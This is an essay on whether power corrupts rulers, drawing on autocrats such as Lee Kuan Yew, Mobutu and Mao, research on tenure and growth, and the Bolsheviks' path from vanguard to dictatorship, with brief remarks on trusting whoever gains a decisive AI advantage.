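People who defend benevolent dictatorship usually argue from the example of Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, rather than from averages. Income per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 when he stepped down. Lee's government built good public housing and was strict about bribery. It also held regular elections, though on terms that made its defeat very unlikely, and locked up opponents without trial, including Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament who spent 23 years in detention.

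Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a military coup in 1961 and directed one of the fastest industrialisations in history. He won three presidential elections, the last of them narrowly, and in 1972 imposed a constitution that let him rule indefinitely. In 1975 his government hanged eight men less than a day after the Supreme Court upheld their sentences, and in 2007 a court in Seoul cleared them. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. The economy kept growing quickly after his death and after the country became a democracy.

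Paul Kagame led the rebel army that ended the Rwandan genocide in 1994 and has been president since 2000. Under him Rwanda has had rapid growth, safe streets and a steep fall in child deaths, and foreign donors have praised him for it. A constitutional change in 2015 allowed him to run again, and he won his latest election, in 2024, with an official 99% of the vote. Rwandan dissidents have died violently abroad, and UN experts have reported that Rwandan troops fought alongside rebels in eastern Congo. In 2019 the *Financial Times* argued that poverty had risen during a period when the government reported a fall, but Rwandan officials denied this. Kagame is still in power, so his rule can't yet be judged as a whole.

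When Robert Mugabe became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, he preached reconciliation with the white minority he had been fighting, and his government rapidly expanded schools and clinics. In 1983 his troops began killing civilians in Matabeleland, a stronghold of his main rival, and they may have killed as many as 20,000. Britain still gave him an honorary knighthood in 1994. It took the knighthood back in 2008, by which time he had also presided over violent land seizures, rigged elections and one of the worst hyperinflations ever recorded. Mugabe may well have got worse with time, but much of the apparent change came from foreigners paying closer attention.

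Admirers of Lee Kuan Yew cite him because Singapore succeeded. Picking successful countries and then looking at who ruled them will turn up impressive autocrats whether such rulers are common or rare. Estimating how often promising autocrats do well requires listing every autocrat who looked promising in his early years and counting how many succeeded.

At the time, it was hard to tell from early signs which autocrats would govern well. Lee became leader of an independent Singapore in August 1965. That November, Joseph Mobutu seized power in Congo, which had far more land and minerals, and Western governments welcomed him as a man who would bring order. According to Rizio and Skali, incomes in Congo fell by at least half during his 32 years in power, while he amassed a fortune of around $5 billion. Journalists and commentators have also called Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines and even Franco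 benevolent autocrats, so the label is weak evidence that a ruler was good.

Lee's record shows that a very powerful ruler can govern well for three decades, so power does not always ruin people. But he might not have governed as well without elections, however lopsided, or without foreign companies that could move their factories elsewhere. Anyone deciding whether to trust a leading AI actor with a decisive advantage would have to choose before seeing how the actor used it, and early in their rule Lee, Mobutu and Mugabe all had admirers.

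### Rulers who gave up power

Three famous rulers willingly gave up power, though their reasons and circumstances were very different. None of them should have done so if power always corrupted people.

George Washington twice gave up power voluntarily. In March 1783 some of his officers, angry that Congress had not paid them, circulated a letter that hinted at defying it. Washington talked them out of it, and in December he resigned his command. In 1796, as president, he announced that he would not seek a third term, although he would probably have won one. These decisions are good evidence about his character because he gave something up each time. But he never held unchecked power. By December 1783 most of his soldiers had gone home, and the thirteen states had their own governments and militias. As president he faced Congress, the courts and a hostile press. His example shows that a person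 can decline to seek absolute power, but not how he would have used it.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla came close to holding unchecked power. He marched his army on Rome twice, and in 82 BC he became dictator without the traditional six-month limit. He posted lists of his enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward. Yet he gave up the dictatorship within about two years and retired to the countryside, where he died in 78 BC. Julius Caesar is supposed to have said that Sulla showed by resigning that he did not know his political ABC. But Sulla had made retirement fairly safe. Most of his dangerous enemies were dead, his supporters filled an enlarged Senate, and tens of thousands of his veterans were living on land he had confiscated for them.

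The emperor Diocletian ruled Rome for about twenty years, then stepped down in AD 305 after a serious illness and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. He made his fellow emperor Maximian retire on the same day. He left behind a system of four co-rulers that was meant to prevent civil war, but it broke down almost at once. When his former colleagues asked him to return, he is said to have told them that they would not ask if they could see the cabbages he had grown. But according to the Christian writer Lactantius, one of the new emperors exiled Diocletian's daughter and ignored his pleas to send her back. Rulers who have seen a predecessor treated this way have good reason to stay in power.

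Some rulers who gave up absolute power had used it brutally. Sulla published lists of enemies to be killed, and many hundreds died. Diocletian began the worst persecution of Christians in Roman history. Their departures also did little to restrain the rulers who followed. Sulla left a constitution that favoured his own side, but his former allies dismantled much of it within ten years. Diocletian handed absolute power to other emperors.

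Rulers who give up power voluntarily are rare enough that the same names keep coming up. Among the monarchs of the states that Ottinger and Voigtländer studied, Charles V gave up his Spanish crowns in 1556 and Christina of Sweden abdicated in 1654. Philip V of Spain abdicated in January 1724, but his son died that summer and he took the throne back. All three passed the crown to a relative. Among twentieth-century presidents, Léopold Senghor of Senegal resigned in 1980 and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania in 1985, each in favour of a successor from his own party. A longer search would add more names, but they would still be very few compared with the hundreds of rulers who died in office or were forced out.

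Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, is perhaps the closest case to an absolute ruler volunteering for checks on his power. He handed the daily running of the government to ministers in 1998, ordered the drafting of a constitution that would let parliament remove a king, and abdicated in 2006, two years before the country's first general election. No revolt forced him to do it, and many of his subjects asked him not to. He said he limited the monarchy because kings are chosen by birth, not merit. But his government had also driven tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking residents out of the country around 1990.

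## What long tenure does to rulers

Unlike the fourth king of Bhutan, who gave power away after more than thirty years on the throne, most rulers who last that long gain more of it, and many govern worse at the end than at the beginning. Muammar Gaddafi was 27 when he overthrew the Libyan monarchy in 1969, and many people saw him as a promising reformer. He ruled for 42 years. According to *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012), the average Libyan's income by 2008 was about a third of what it had been in the mid-1960s.

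A ruler's character is only one of the things that can change during a long tenure. He also ages, his old comrades die or fall out with him, and his officials learn what he likes to hear.

### Growth and years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden tested whether Libya was typical, using annual data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Their main variable was how many years the current ruler had been in office. It averaged nine and a half years, and 40 leaders lasted more than twenty. They estimated how growth in income per person varied with time in office, allowing for investment, trade, schooling, population growth and fixed differences between countries.

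Each extra year in office went with annual growth about 0.13 percentage points lower. A ruler's twentieth year would therefore be about 2.5 points worse than his first, in countries where incomes grew by only 1.6% a year on average. If growth really fell in a straight line like this, incomes after twenty years would be more than a fifth lower than if growth had stayed at its first-year rate. The estimate is smaller in other samples, but it always points the same way:

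| Sample | Fall in annual growth for each extra year in office (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Africa and the Near East, 1960–2009 | 0.13 |
| Same region, 1960–1991 | 0.10 |
| Same region, 1992–2009 | 0.09 |
| Same region, using five-year averages | 0.09 |
| Latin America added | 0.09 |

Inflation also rose with years in office, and 20 to 25 years under one ruler lowered a country's democracy score by about one point on a scale from −10 to 10.

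Long tenure had no detectable effect on growth in oil-producing countries, or in countries such as Egypt and Ethiopia that had been states long before the 1960s. If long tenure alone corrupted rulers, it should have corrupted them there too. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that older states have institutions that restrain a ruler, and that a ruler with oil can enrich himself without taking from the rest of the economy. Oil may only have hidden the damage, since democratic institutions still deteriorated in the oil states.

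One of their explanations comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who expects to stay in one place has a reason to let his victims prosper, because he can then take more from them every year, while one who is about to move on takes everything. A dictator who is old or expects a coup starts to act like the second bandit because his incentives have changed, though his character may not have. The Brazilian mayors similarly stole more when they could not seek another term.

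A straight-line decline is probably too simple. Papaioannou and van Zanden expected decent early years followed by decline, but could not test for this properly because their measures of a straight and a curved effect overlapped too much. *Duration of Heads of State in Power and Economic Growth* (Hibrahim and Epo, 2023) studied 41 sub-Saharan countries between 1990 and 2016 and found that the returns to a leader's time in office diminish after about twelve years. This fits the expected pattern better than a steady decline from the first day.

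### How rulers remove the people who could stop them

Nearly every dictator starts with partners, such as the officers who joined his coup or the senior members of his party. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* treats their relationship as a contest. The dictator can use his position to take more power at his partners' expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

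Suppose a minister would lose *L* if he let the dictator's latest move pass, and *F* if he joined a coup that failed. The coup would succeed with probability *p*. Leaving out most of the detail of Svolik's model, the minister should join when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *L*

Suppose a minister would lose 100 if an attempt to remove the dictator failed, because he would be killed, and 20 if he accepted the dictator's latest move. He should join the attempt only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the dictator takes something worth just 5, the chance has to be above 95%, so the minister will almost certainly put up with it. But each concession lets the dictator put more of his own men in charge of troops, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. When the dictator threatens something worth 60, a chance above 40% would be enough, but by then the real chance may be 10%. The minister may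 also be unsure what the dictator is up to, which makes waiting even more tempting.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the ruler's partners can still make a believable threat, and established once they can't. If AI replaced soldiers and police, *p* would be close to zero from the start.

Political scientists call this process personalisation. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measured it with eight yes-or-no questions about every dictatorship in every year from 1946 to 2010. As Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, explain, four of the questions concern the party and the government:

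- whether appointments to high office depend on loyalty to the leader
- whether he created a new party after taking power
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions

The other four concern the security forces:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus
- whether he promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire
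- whether he has created a paramilitary force or guard of his own
- whether he imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial

A statistical model combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1, much as examiners can estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers.

On average the score rises quickly in a leader's first years and levels off after about twenty, and new dictators concentrate more on the military than on the party. This timing fits poorly with the idea that long exposure to power gradually makes rulers want more of it. A ruler who starts dismantling the checks in his second year probably wanted to be rid of them already, or feared what his partners would do with them. But the leaders in the data lasted under nine years on average, so the later part of the curve is based on the few who survived that long. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out that we should expect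 rulers who have lasted longer to have more control anyway.

Averages also hide sudden jumps in a ruler's personal power. Gaddafi at first governed with a council of twelve officers, and in 1972 he made one of them prime minister. In 1975, six years after he took power, some members of the council and other officers tried to overthrow him and failed. This threat prompted him to cut the council to five members, abolish it in 1977, and fill sensitive security posts with men from his own tribe and later his family. After a failed coup, a ruler knows which colleagues to fear, and the rest are too weak to object for a while.

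Personalist rule, in which one person holds most of the power, seems to matter more for how a country fares than autocracy in itself. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies where a party or other institution shared power, and 1.4% in personalist ones. Across many definitions and data sources, whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist group. Low private investment, poor public services and conflict all seem to contribute. Comparisons between countries cannot prove that one-man rule caused the slow growth, since a country in trouble may be easier for one man to dominate.

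This appears to conflict with Papaioannou and van Zanden, who found that each extra year in office reduced growth about twice as much in single-party regimes as in monarchies. The explanation may be that rulers controlled many of Africa's ruling parties. Mobutu founded his own party in 1967 and made every citizen of Congo a member, so it did nothing to restrain him.

Institutions with independent members can restrain a leader for a long time, as party insiders did in China after Mao. Even dictatorships without a parliament or party often have a ruling council or politburo that may do this, according to Boix and Svolik (2009). The political scientist Andrew Leber and his co-authors argue that members of such an "old guard" must trust each other enough to act together, and that the Chinese arrangement lasted more than three decades (described in PRI, 2022). Blattman and colleagues now count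 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin among the rulers who have systematically removed such checks.

### The dictator's dilemma and China's false harvests

A ruler who removes independent colleagues also loses the people most likely to tell him he is wrong. This leads to what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the more they profess loyalty, and the harder it is for him to distinguish supporters from people waiting for a chance to get rid of him. Ministers leave out bad news about the economy because it is dangerous to deliver. He knows this, so he stops believing them even when they are honest.

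According to Papaioannou and van Zanden, many dictators begin as leaders of a team. As mistrust spreads over time, they may replace the more independent members with relatives or with people who tell them what they want to hear, and their decisions get worse. Wintrobe thought dictators deal with uncertainty about others' loyalty by repressing people and buying support, both of which are expensive. Blattman and colleagues add that insecure rulers may prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones.

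The deadliest example is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country in a few years by moving peasants into huge communes. In 1956 the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, and other leaders had persuaded the party to slow down an earlier push for rapid growth. At the start of 1958 Mao denounced them for it, and Zhou publicly criticised himself. By the time the Leap began that year, officials at every level had seen what happened to people who urged caution.

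Officials competed to report miraculous harvests. A commune in Hubei province claimed a rice yield of nearly 37,000 *jin* per *mu* (about 277 tonnes per hectare), roughly a hundred times a normal crop. To show visitors such yields, officials dug up ripe plants from many fields and packed them into one. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million.

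Grain figures passed from the production team to the brigade, commune, county, prefecture, province and finally Beijing. If the official at each of those six steps had added just 11%, the total would have been 1.87 times the true figure, which is about the size of the actual error. Some officials lied far more than that, but a system can go badly wrong even when everybody exaggerates only a little and assumes that the figures from below are roughly right.

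The state based its grain levies on the claimed harvests. *Hungry Ghosts*, by the journalist Jasper Becker, gives figures for Guangshan county in Henan province. In 1959, officials there reported a harvest of about 239,000 tonnes and set a levy of 75,500 tonnes, a little under a third. The actual harvest was about 88,000 tonnes, so the levy came to about 85% of the crop. When officials couldn't collect it all, they concluded that the peasants were hiding grain and used violence to find it. China exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain that year.

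Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many demographers put it at about 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter, using provincial party archives, estimated at least 45 million. The estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died in normal years.

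Bad information is only part of the explanation, because Mao was not completely deceived. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials asking them to report honest yields. That July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticising the Leap. Mao circulated the letter to the other leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him, and the party then punished more than three million people as "rightists". Grain collections rose, and the worst of the famine followed. Reports like those of 1958 would have misled any ruler, however kind, but Mao's own choices had made honesty dangerous, and he repeated them when he had good reason to know better.

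Mao had governed China for only nine years when the Great Leap Forward began, so this kind of failure depends more on fear than on long tenure. An AI adviser that fears nobody might not solve the problem, since a ruler could still choose one that flatters him.

### Hubris and old age

*The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), the journal version of the growth study, added a change in the ruler's personality to the explanation. Papaioannou and van Zanden called this change the winner effect, a term the psychologist Ian Robertson used for his idea that success and power alter the brain. But their results concern growth, inflation and institutions, so they cannot show whether rulers' personalities changed.

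In a 2009 article in the journal *Brain*, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a mental change they called hubris syndrome. In their account, a leader develops it by holding great power for some years, especially after a big success and with few constraints, and usually recovers after leaving office.

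They listed fourteen symptoms and required at least three for a diagnosis. One had to come from a group of five that they thought did not belong to any recognised personality disorder:

- identifying oneself with the nation
- using the royal "we"
- being certain that history or God will prove one right
- restless, reckless behaviour
- letting moral conviction override questions of cost and practicality

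Most of the other nine symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. Among the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years, Owen and Davidson diagnosed the syndrome in George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. Thatcher's statement "We have become a grandmother," made to reporters in 1989, illustrates the syndrome.

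If the syndrome exists, it is direct evidence that power changes people, but the case for it is weak. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and the public record, and they knew how each career had ended. Chamberlain's confidence looks like a symptom because Hitler invaded Poland, but it might have looked like resolve if his policy had succeeded. The diagnosis requires only three of fourteen symptoms, which is a low bar for anyone who has fought their way to the top of politics. Owen had also led a party that opposed Thatcher's. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to diagnose public figures they have not examined.

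In 2014, Peter Garrard and colleagues took a more objective approach, comparing transcripts of Thatcher and Blair with those of John Major, whom Owen and Davidson had not diagnosed. Blair used the words "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on, which fits the idea that he changed in office. But the ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's terms than at any point in Major's. Because that gap was there from the start, it looks more like a difference between people. Three prime ministers are too few to settle whether long tenure changes rulers, and none of them held power for longer than twelve years.

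The effects of ageing are less controversial. Reasoning speed and memory tend to decline in later life, while vocabulary and general knowledge last longer, and a ruler who can't be removed may stay in office throughout this decline. Habib Bourguiba led Tunisia for three decades until 1987, when his prime minister had doctors declare him unfit at 84. António Salazar, who had run Portugal since 1932, lost his post after a brain injury in 1968, but the people around him let him believe he was still in charge until he died two years later. Power doesn't cause this decline, which also affects people who have none, but long tenure makes it more likely to happen in office. It is therefore a reason to doubt that even a well-meaning ruler's judgment will stay sound.

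A ruler's age and tenure increase together, so researchers would have to separate their effects by comparing rulers of the same age who took power at different times. If one 70-year-old governs worse after thirty years in office than another 70-year-old does after five, tenure looks more likely than age to be responsible.

### Who survives long enough to be studied

That comparison would still be flawed, because a leader who has ruled for thirty years is atypical. Chisadza (2020), in *Leaders and tenures in sub-Saharan Africa*, reported preliminary results suggesting that older leaders, career politicians and former rebels tend to stay longer, while better-educated leaders tend to leave sooner. Strong institutions shorten tenures. A former rebel commander in a weak state might govern badly in his 25th year even if the previous 24 had not changed him.

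Luck can also make rulers seem to get worse over time. Treisman (2012) found in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* that faster growth raises a leader's chance of staying in power, whereas Papaioannou and van Zanden's main estimates treat the length of a ruler's tenure as independent of growth. Suppose 100 rulers take office, and luck gives half of them 4% growth in their first five years and the other half none. If 80% of the lucky rulers and 40% of the unlucky ones keep power, 40 lucky rulers and 20 unlucky ones remain. Growth under those 60 averaged 2.7% in the first five years. In the next five, luck is again split evenly, so their average falls to 2%. A chart of the remaining rulers would show a decline, although none of them had become worse at governing.

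Survivorship can also bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Rulers who deteriorate badly may lose power first. In that case, those still in office after twenty years deteriorated least, and the true effect of tenure is larger than the estimates. Nobody has shown which bias is bigger.

Kolstad (2021), in *What happens to growth when a long-term political leader leaves office?*, studied 37 countries where a ruler of twenty years or more left office between 1971 and 2005. Growth over the following decade at best matched its earlier level and at worst fell well short of it. The results were no better after orderly departures than after irregular ones, so the turmoil of a coup or revolution probably doesn't explain them. If the ruler's declining judgment had been the main problem, growth should have recovered somewhat under a new ruler, as it did in China after Mao. Kolstad suspects that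 long-serving leaders concentrate power and leave the political or economic system in a state that harms their successors. However, the results would look similar if the ruler had never caused the slow growth.

Long tenure seems to make leaders less willing to reform. Treisman found that conservatism grows with time in office, and that rising incomes usually lead to more democracy only after the incumbent has gone. This finding comes closest to showing a change in the ruler, since the same person seems to become more rigid. But it also fits a ruler whose outlook has stayed the same while his risks have grown. About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions, and about a third involved open violence (figures cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016). A dictator in his second year may be able to retire quietly, but after twenty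 years of jailing rivals he has far more enemies, and a free election could put him on trial.

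## Revolutionary movements that took power in the name of others

Unlike most dictators who stayed in office for decades, revolutionary leaders often promised to give up power. They said they would hold it for workers, peasants or a colonised nation until those people could govern themselves, and many had gone to prison for the cause long before they could gain anything from it. A company or government that planned to use a decisive advantage in AI to get the world through a dangerous period and then hand power back would be making much the same promise.

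### Lenin's vanguard

A vanguard is a small organised group that takes power claiming to act for a larger population until that population can rule itself. People usually trace the idea to Lenin's *What Is To Be Done?*, published in 1902, fifteen years before his Bolshevik party took power in Russia. The pamphlet deals with the narrower problem of how socialists could survive the tsar's political police. Lenin described a typical circle of students who got to know some workers, printed leaflets and began planning a demonstration. Then the police, who usually knew who the leaders were and had waited for the right moment, arrested them.

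Lenin's solution was a small group of professional revolutionaries. He argued that a movement cannot last without a stable group of leaders, and that this need increases as the movement grows, because demagogues can mislead newcomers. He thought that under an autocracy, a small group trained to evade the police would be harder to break up than a large one, and that a secret core would allow more people to take part in the open work around it.

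Lenin admitted that such a group could not be democratic, because party democracy requires open proceedings and elections to every office, which are impossible when people hide their names from most of their comrades. Members would have to rely on "complete, comradely, mutual confidence" and on one another's readiness to get rid of anyone unworthy. He said that politically free countries took elections for granted, and called the German socialist party democratic because it worked in public. This part of his argument should have lapsed when the tsar fell in 1917.

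In *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would fight for better wages without arriving at socialism, so revolutionaries had to bring them political knowledge from outside. A group that believes this has a reason to overrule the people it represents even when the police are not pursuing it. Critics such as Noam Chomsky, whom O'Toole quotes, see the pamphlet as a plan for rule by intellectuals, while its defenders can point out that much of it is advice on working underground.

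The promise that power would be temporary came from Karl Marx, and Lenin repeated it in *The State and Revolution*, written in the summer of 1917. Workers would rule over the old propertied classes only until classes had disappeared. Voters could recall any official, no official would earn more than a workman, and the state would eventually wither away. Lenin deliberately left open how long the withering away would take.

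### The warnings

In 1873 the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin predicted that a workers' state would turn into rule by a minority. He wrote that the new governors would be "former workers", who would look down on ordinary workers and come to represent only themselves. This is the change hypothesis, and the only evidence he offered for it in this passage was "the nature of men". He thought Marxists consoled themselves with the belief that their dictatorship would be "transitional and short". Marx copied long passages of Bakunin's book into a notebook and argued with them line by line, and the notes were published after his death as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* (1926).

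Marx replied to Bakunin that a factory owner does not stop being a capitalist when he joins the town council, so a worker need not stop being a worker when he takes office. The comparison is weak because the factory owner keeps his factory, whereas a worker who becomes a minister leaves the workshop and depends on his new post for a living. Marx also cited the manager of a cooperative factory, but the members of a cooperative can usually dismiss their manager. His deeper reply was that domination comes from economic classes and would end with them. If he was wrong about that, nothing in his account would make the new rulers leave. Bakunin was also inconsistent in his criticism of hidden power, since he hoped that a secret network of his own friends would steer popular uprisings.

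Leon Trotsky made a more detailed prediction in *Our Political Tasks* (1904), written after he had sided against Lenin in a party split. He argued that Lenin's methods would lead the party organisation to substitute itself for the party, then the central committee to substitute itself for the organisation, and finally a dictator to replace the central committee. He thought this would happen because Marxists distinguish what workers actually want from their "objective" interests, which theory is supposed to reveal. Leaders who think they already know those interests, he wrote, can claim the backing of history without asking anybody.

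Trotsky thought the party could resist the tendency he described, and his remedy, according to the British Trotskyist Tony Cliff, was a mass party under democratic control. He nonetheless helped bring about the danger he had foreseen, joining the Bolsheviks in 1917 and becoming one of the most powerful people in the new government. The pamphlet then fell into obscurity, according to the Marxists Internet Archive.

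The Polish-German socialist Rosa Luxemburg admired the Bolsheviks, so her criticism of them carries more weight than an enemy's would. In *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison in 1918 after they had taken power, she argued that nobody had a finished plan for socialism, so any government that tried to build it would make mistakes and need people free to point them out. She warned that without general elections, a free press and freedom of assembly, public life would "fall asleep" and a few dozen leaders would rule, of whom perhaps a dozen would really decide. The leaders would occasionally invite workers to meetings to applaud speeches and approve resolutions. She also thought corruption was inevitable without public control.

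Luxemburg wrote that the world war, the German occupation and the failure of German workers to revolt had forced much of this on the Bolsheviks, and that it would be superhuman to create a perfect democracy in such conditions. She did not blame their characters. She thought the danger would begin when they made "a virtue of necessity" and presented emergency measures as the right way to build socialism. Her text was first published in 1922, after her murder. She may have softened her view before she died, since John Marot argues that her ideas moved closer to Lenin's in the last months of her life.

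These three warnings are famous partly because they came true, and people rarely reprint failed predictions. They are most useful for the mechanisms they describe. Bakunin thought that holding office changes people, Trotsky that people who claim to know others' interests see no need to consult them, and Luxemburg that emergency measures become principles.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

Marx had asked Bakunin whether a whole trade union sits on its own executive committee. A generation later the sociologist Robert Michels, who had been a member of the German socialist party, studied what happens to those who do. He published his conclusions in *Political Parties* in 1911, and Michels's *Oligarchy* (1970) reprints long extracts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

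1. People without money or status can resist stronger opponents only by organising.
2. A large organisation cannot decide everything in a general meeting, so it needs delegates.
3. The work grows specialised, and the delegates gain knowledge that ordinary members lack and cannot easily check.
4. Leaders therefore become hard to replace, and come to regard their posts as their own property.
5. Most members are glad to let somebody else do the work.
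6. So the leaders escape the members' control, whatever the rules say.

Michels's evidence included a 1906 dispute in which 24 of the 27 socialist members of the Italian parliament disagreed with their party's rank and file about a general strike. They resigned their seats and appealed to the voters, who re-elected all but three. Michels thought that leaders who threaten to resign appear to be submitting to their followers but are really reminding the followers that they cannot manage alone. In Berlin, 101 of 141 students at the party's school either already worked for the labour movement or got a job in it as soon as they finished. The other forty went back to manual labour, and Michels noted that such people were apt to resent the party.

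Michels thought oligarchy followed from organisation itself, so one lasting exception would refute the strict form of his law. In 1956 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described one, an American printers' union in which two internal parties had competed for decades and regularly voted each other out. The union may be hard to copy, because its members were well paid and worked unusual hours, which led them to socialise with each other. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) still accepts that full-time officials at least tend to take over large parties.

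The law explains why leaders become hard to control, but it doesn't show that power corrupts them. Leaders who are hard to remove may still serve their members well, and the German socialists whom Michels criticised never stopped anybody from leaving the party or voting for another one. Whether such leaders become dangerous depends on whether their followers have an alternative, and they have none when one party has a monopoly on the state.

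### The Bolsheviks from 1917 to 1921

Luxemburg's distinction between necessity and principle suggests a way to judge why the Bolsheviks took each step. If a real emergency forced a measure on them, we would expect it to have ended when the emergency did. If they were applying their doctrine, we would expect them to have stated the principle before they took power. If their motives had changed, we would expect actions that neither the danger nor the doctrine explains.

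Six weeks after taking power in November 1917, the Bolshevik government set up a political police force called the Cheka, saying it needed to stop sabotage, including a strike by civil servants. At first the Cheka was supposed to impose penalties such as confiscating property and withdrawing ration cards, and to pass serious cases to a court. In February 1918, with German troops advancing, the government let it shoot certain suspects on the spot. That August one attacker wounded Lenin and another killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and the Cheka then began the mass executions known as the Red Terror. Estimates of how many people it killed during the civil war range from tens of thousands to well over 100,000.

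Each of these expansions followed a real threat, which explains much of the growth but not why the Bolsheviks kept a political police force after they had won. In 1922 they renamed the Cheka and reduced its powers on paper, but they restored many of those powers within a year.

The Bolsheviks next closed the Constituent Assembly, which had been elected to write a constitution. They had spent much of 1917 accusing the previous government of delaying the election. They let it go ahead in November and won about a quarter of the votes, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, supported mainly by peasants, won about 40%. The assembly met on 18 January 1918. According to *The Russian Revolution (pamphlet)*, an encyclopedia article about Luxemburg's text, the Bolsheviks dissolved it after only thirteen hours.

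Lenin said that the candidate lists were out of date, because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split since drawing them up, and that people had voted before they understood the revolution. Both were reasons to hold another election, but the government never held one. He also argued that the soviets, the councils elected by workers, soldiers and peasants, were a higher form of democracy than any parliament. He had said in April 1917 that he wanted a republic of soviets, not a parliamentary one, and Luxemburg also understood him and Trotsky to be rejecting on principle a parliament elected by universal suffrage. In closing the assembly, the Bolsheviks were therefore mostly following their stated doctrine, although voters in 1917 had heard them demand the assembly much more loudly than they had heard that doctrine. The Bolsheviks had also been in office for only ten weeks, which is very little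 time for power to change anyone.

The Bolsheviks claimed that soviets were the better democracy, but they broke that principle to stay in power when they lost soviet elections. In the spring of 1918 other socialist parties won control of soviets in a number of provincial cities, and the Bolsheviks shut down or overrode several of them. In June they expelled two of those parties from the national soviet's executive committee. Full-scale civil war had begun by then, and some members of those parties had sided with the rebels, but some of the local closures came earlier. Either the Bolsheviks' motives had changed within months, or party rule had always mattered more to them than the soviets did.

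The civil war was certainly an emergency. Levitsky and Way (2022) point out in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that the Bolsheviks had almost no presence outside the major cities when they took power, and that British, French, Japanese and American forces backed the White armies fighting them. The Bolsheviks had also provoked some of this opposition by abolishing private property and refusing to repay Russia's foreign debts. To feed the army and the cities, they sent armed detachments to seize grain from peasants. Some Bolsheviks came to regard these seizures as a short cut to communism, the mistake Luxemburg had warned about.

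The main White armies had lost by the end of 1920, so two events of March 1921 are the best test of the emergency explanation. At Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, sailors who had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917 rebelled. They demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. The government blamed the revolt on a White general and foreign agents, and feared that enemy ships could reach the fortress once the ice melted. But Lenin conceded that month that the rebels did not want the Whites either. Troops stormed the base across the ice, and courts sentenced more than 2,000 people to death.

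Meanwhile, the party's tenth congress banned factions, meaning organised groups within the party with their own programmes. Lenin argued that enemies would exploit any split at such a dangerous moment. He seems to have meant the ban to be temporary, or at least flexible. When a delegate proposed forbidding members to elect future congresses on rival platforms, Lenin objected that a serious disagreement might make such elections necessary.

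The same congress replaced grain seizures with a fixed tax, and soon the government allowed private trade again. The Bolsheviks were relaxing their emergency economic policies as the war ended, but they tightened their political ones, which the emergency alone can't explain. Doctrine doesn't explain the suppression of Kronstadt either, because the sailors were asking for freely elected soviets, which the Bolsheviks claimed to believe in. The remaining explanation is that the Bolsheviks wanted to keep power, though not necessarily out of personal greed, since they believed the revolution would fail without them. Like other dictators who had made many enemies, they also had good reason to fear losing power in a free vote after three years of executions.

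Selection partly explains what happened next. Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922 and later used the ban on factions against his rivals. Lenin, by then very ill, dictated a letter recommending that the party remove him from the post. After Lenin's death the other leaders kept Stalin, which left him in control of a party apparatus that its builders had meant to use for only a few years. Trotsky had supported the ban himself. Levitsky and Way describe how he pledged loyalty to the ruling group that had excluded him, even though he despised Stalin, because he and other dissidents feared creating a rival party.

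### Djilas and the new class

Milovan Djilas saw from the inside what followed the founding years of communist rule in Yugoslavia. He had fought the Germans as a partisan and was one of the closest colleagues of the country's leader, Tito, until 1954, when the party removed him from its leadership for criticising it in print. He was in prison when his book *The New Class* was published in New York in 1957.

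Djilas argued that communist revolutions had abolished the old owning class and created a new one made up of party officials. On paper, factories and land belonged to everybody, but the officials decided who used them and how to divide the profits, and Djilas thought this control amounted to ownership. The officials also took the best houses, cars and holidays for themselves. Djilas's account extends Michels's argument to officials who had a monopoly on jobs and property as well as party posts.

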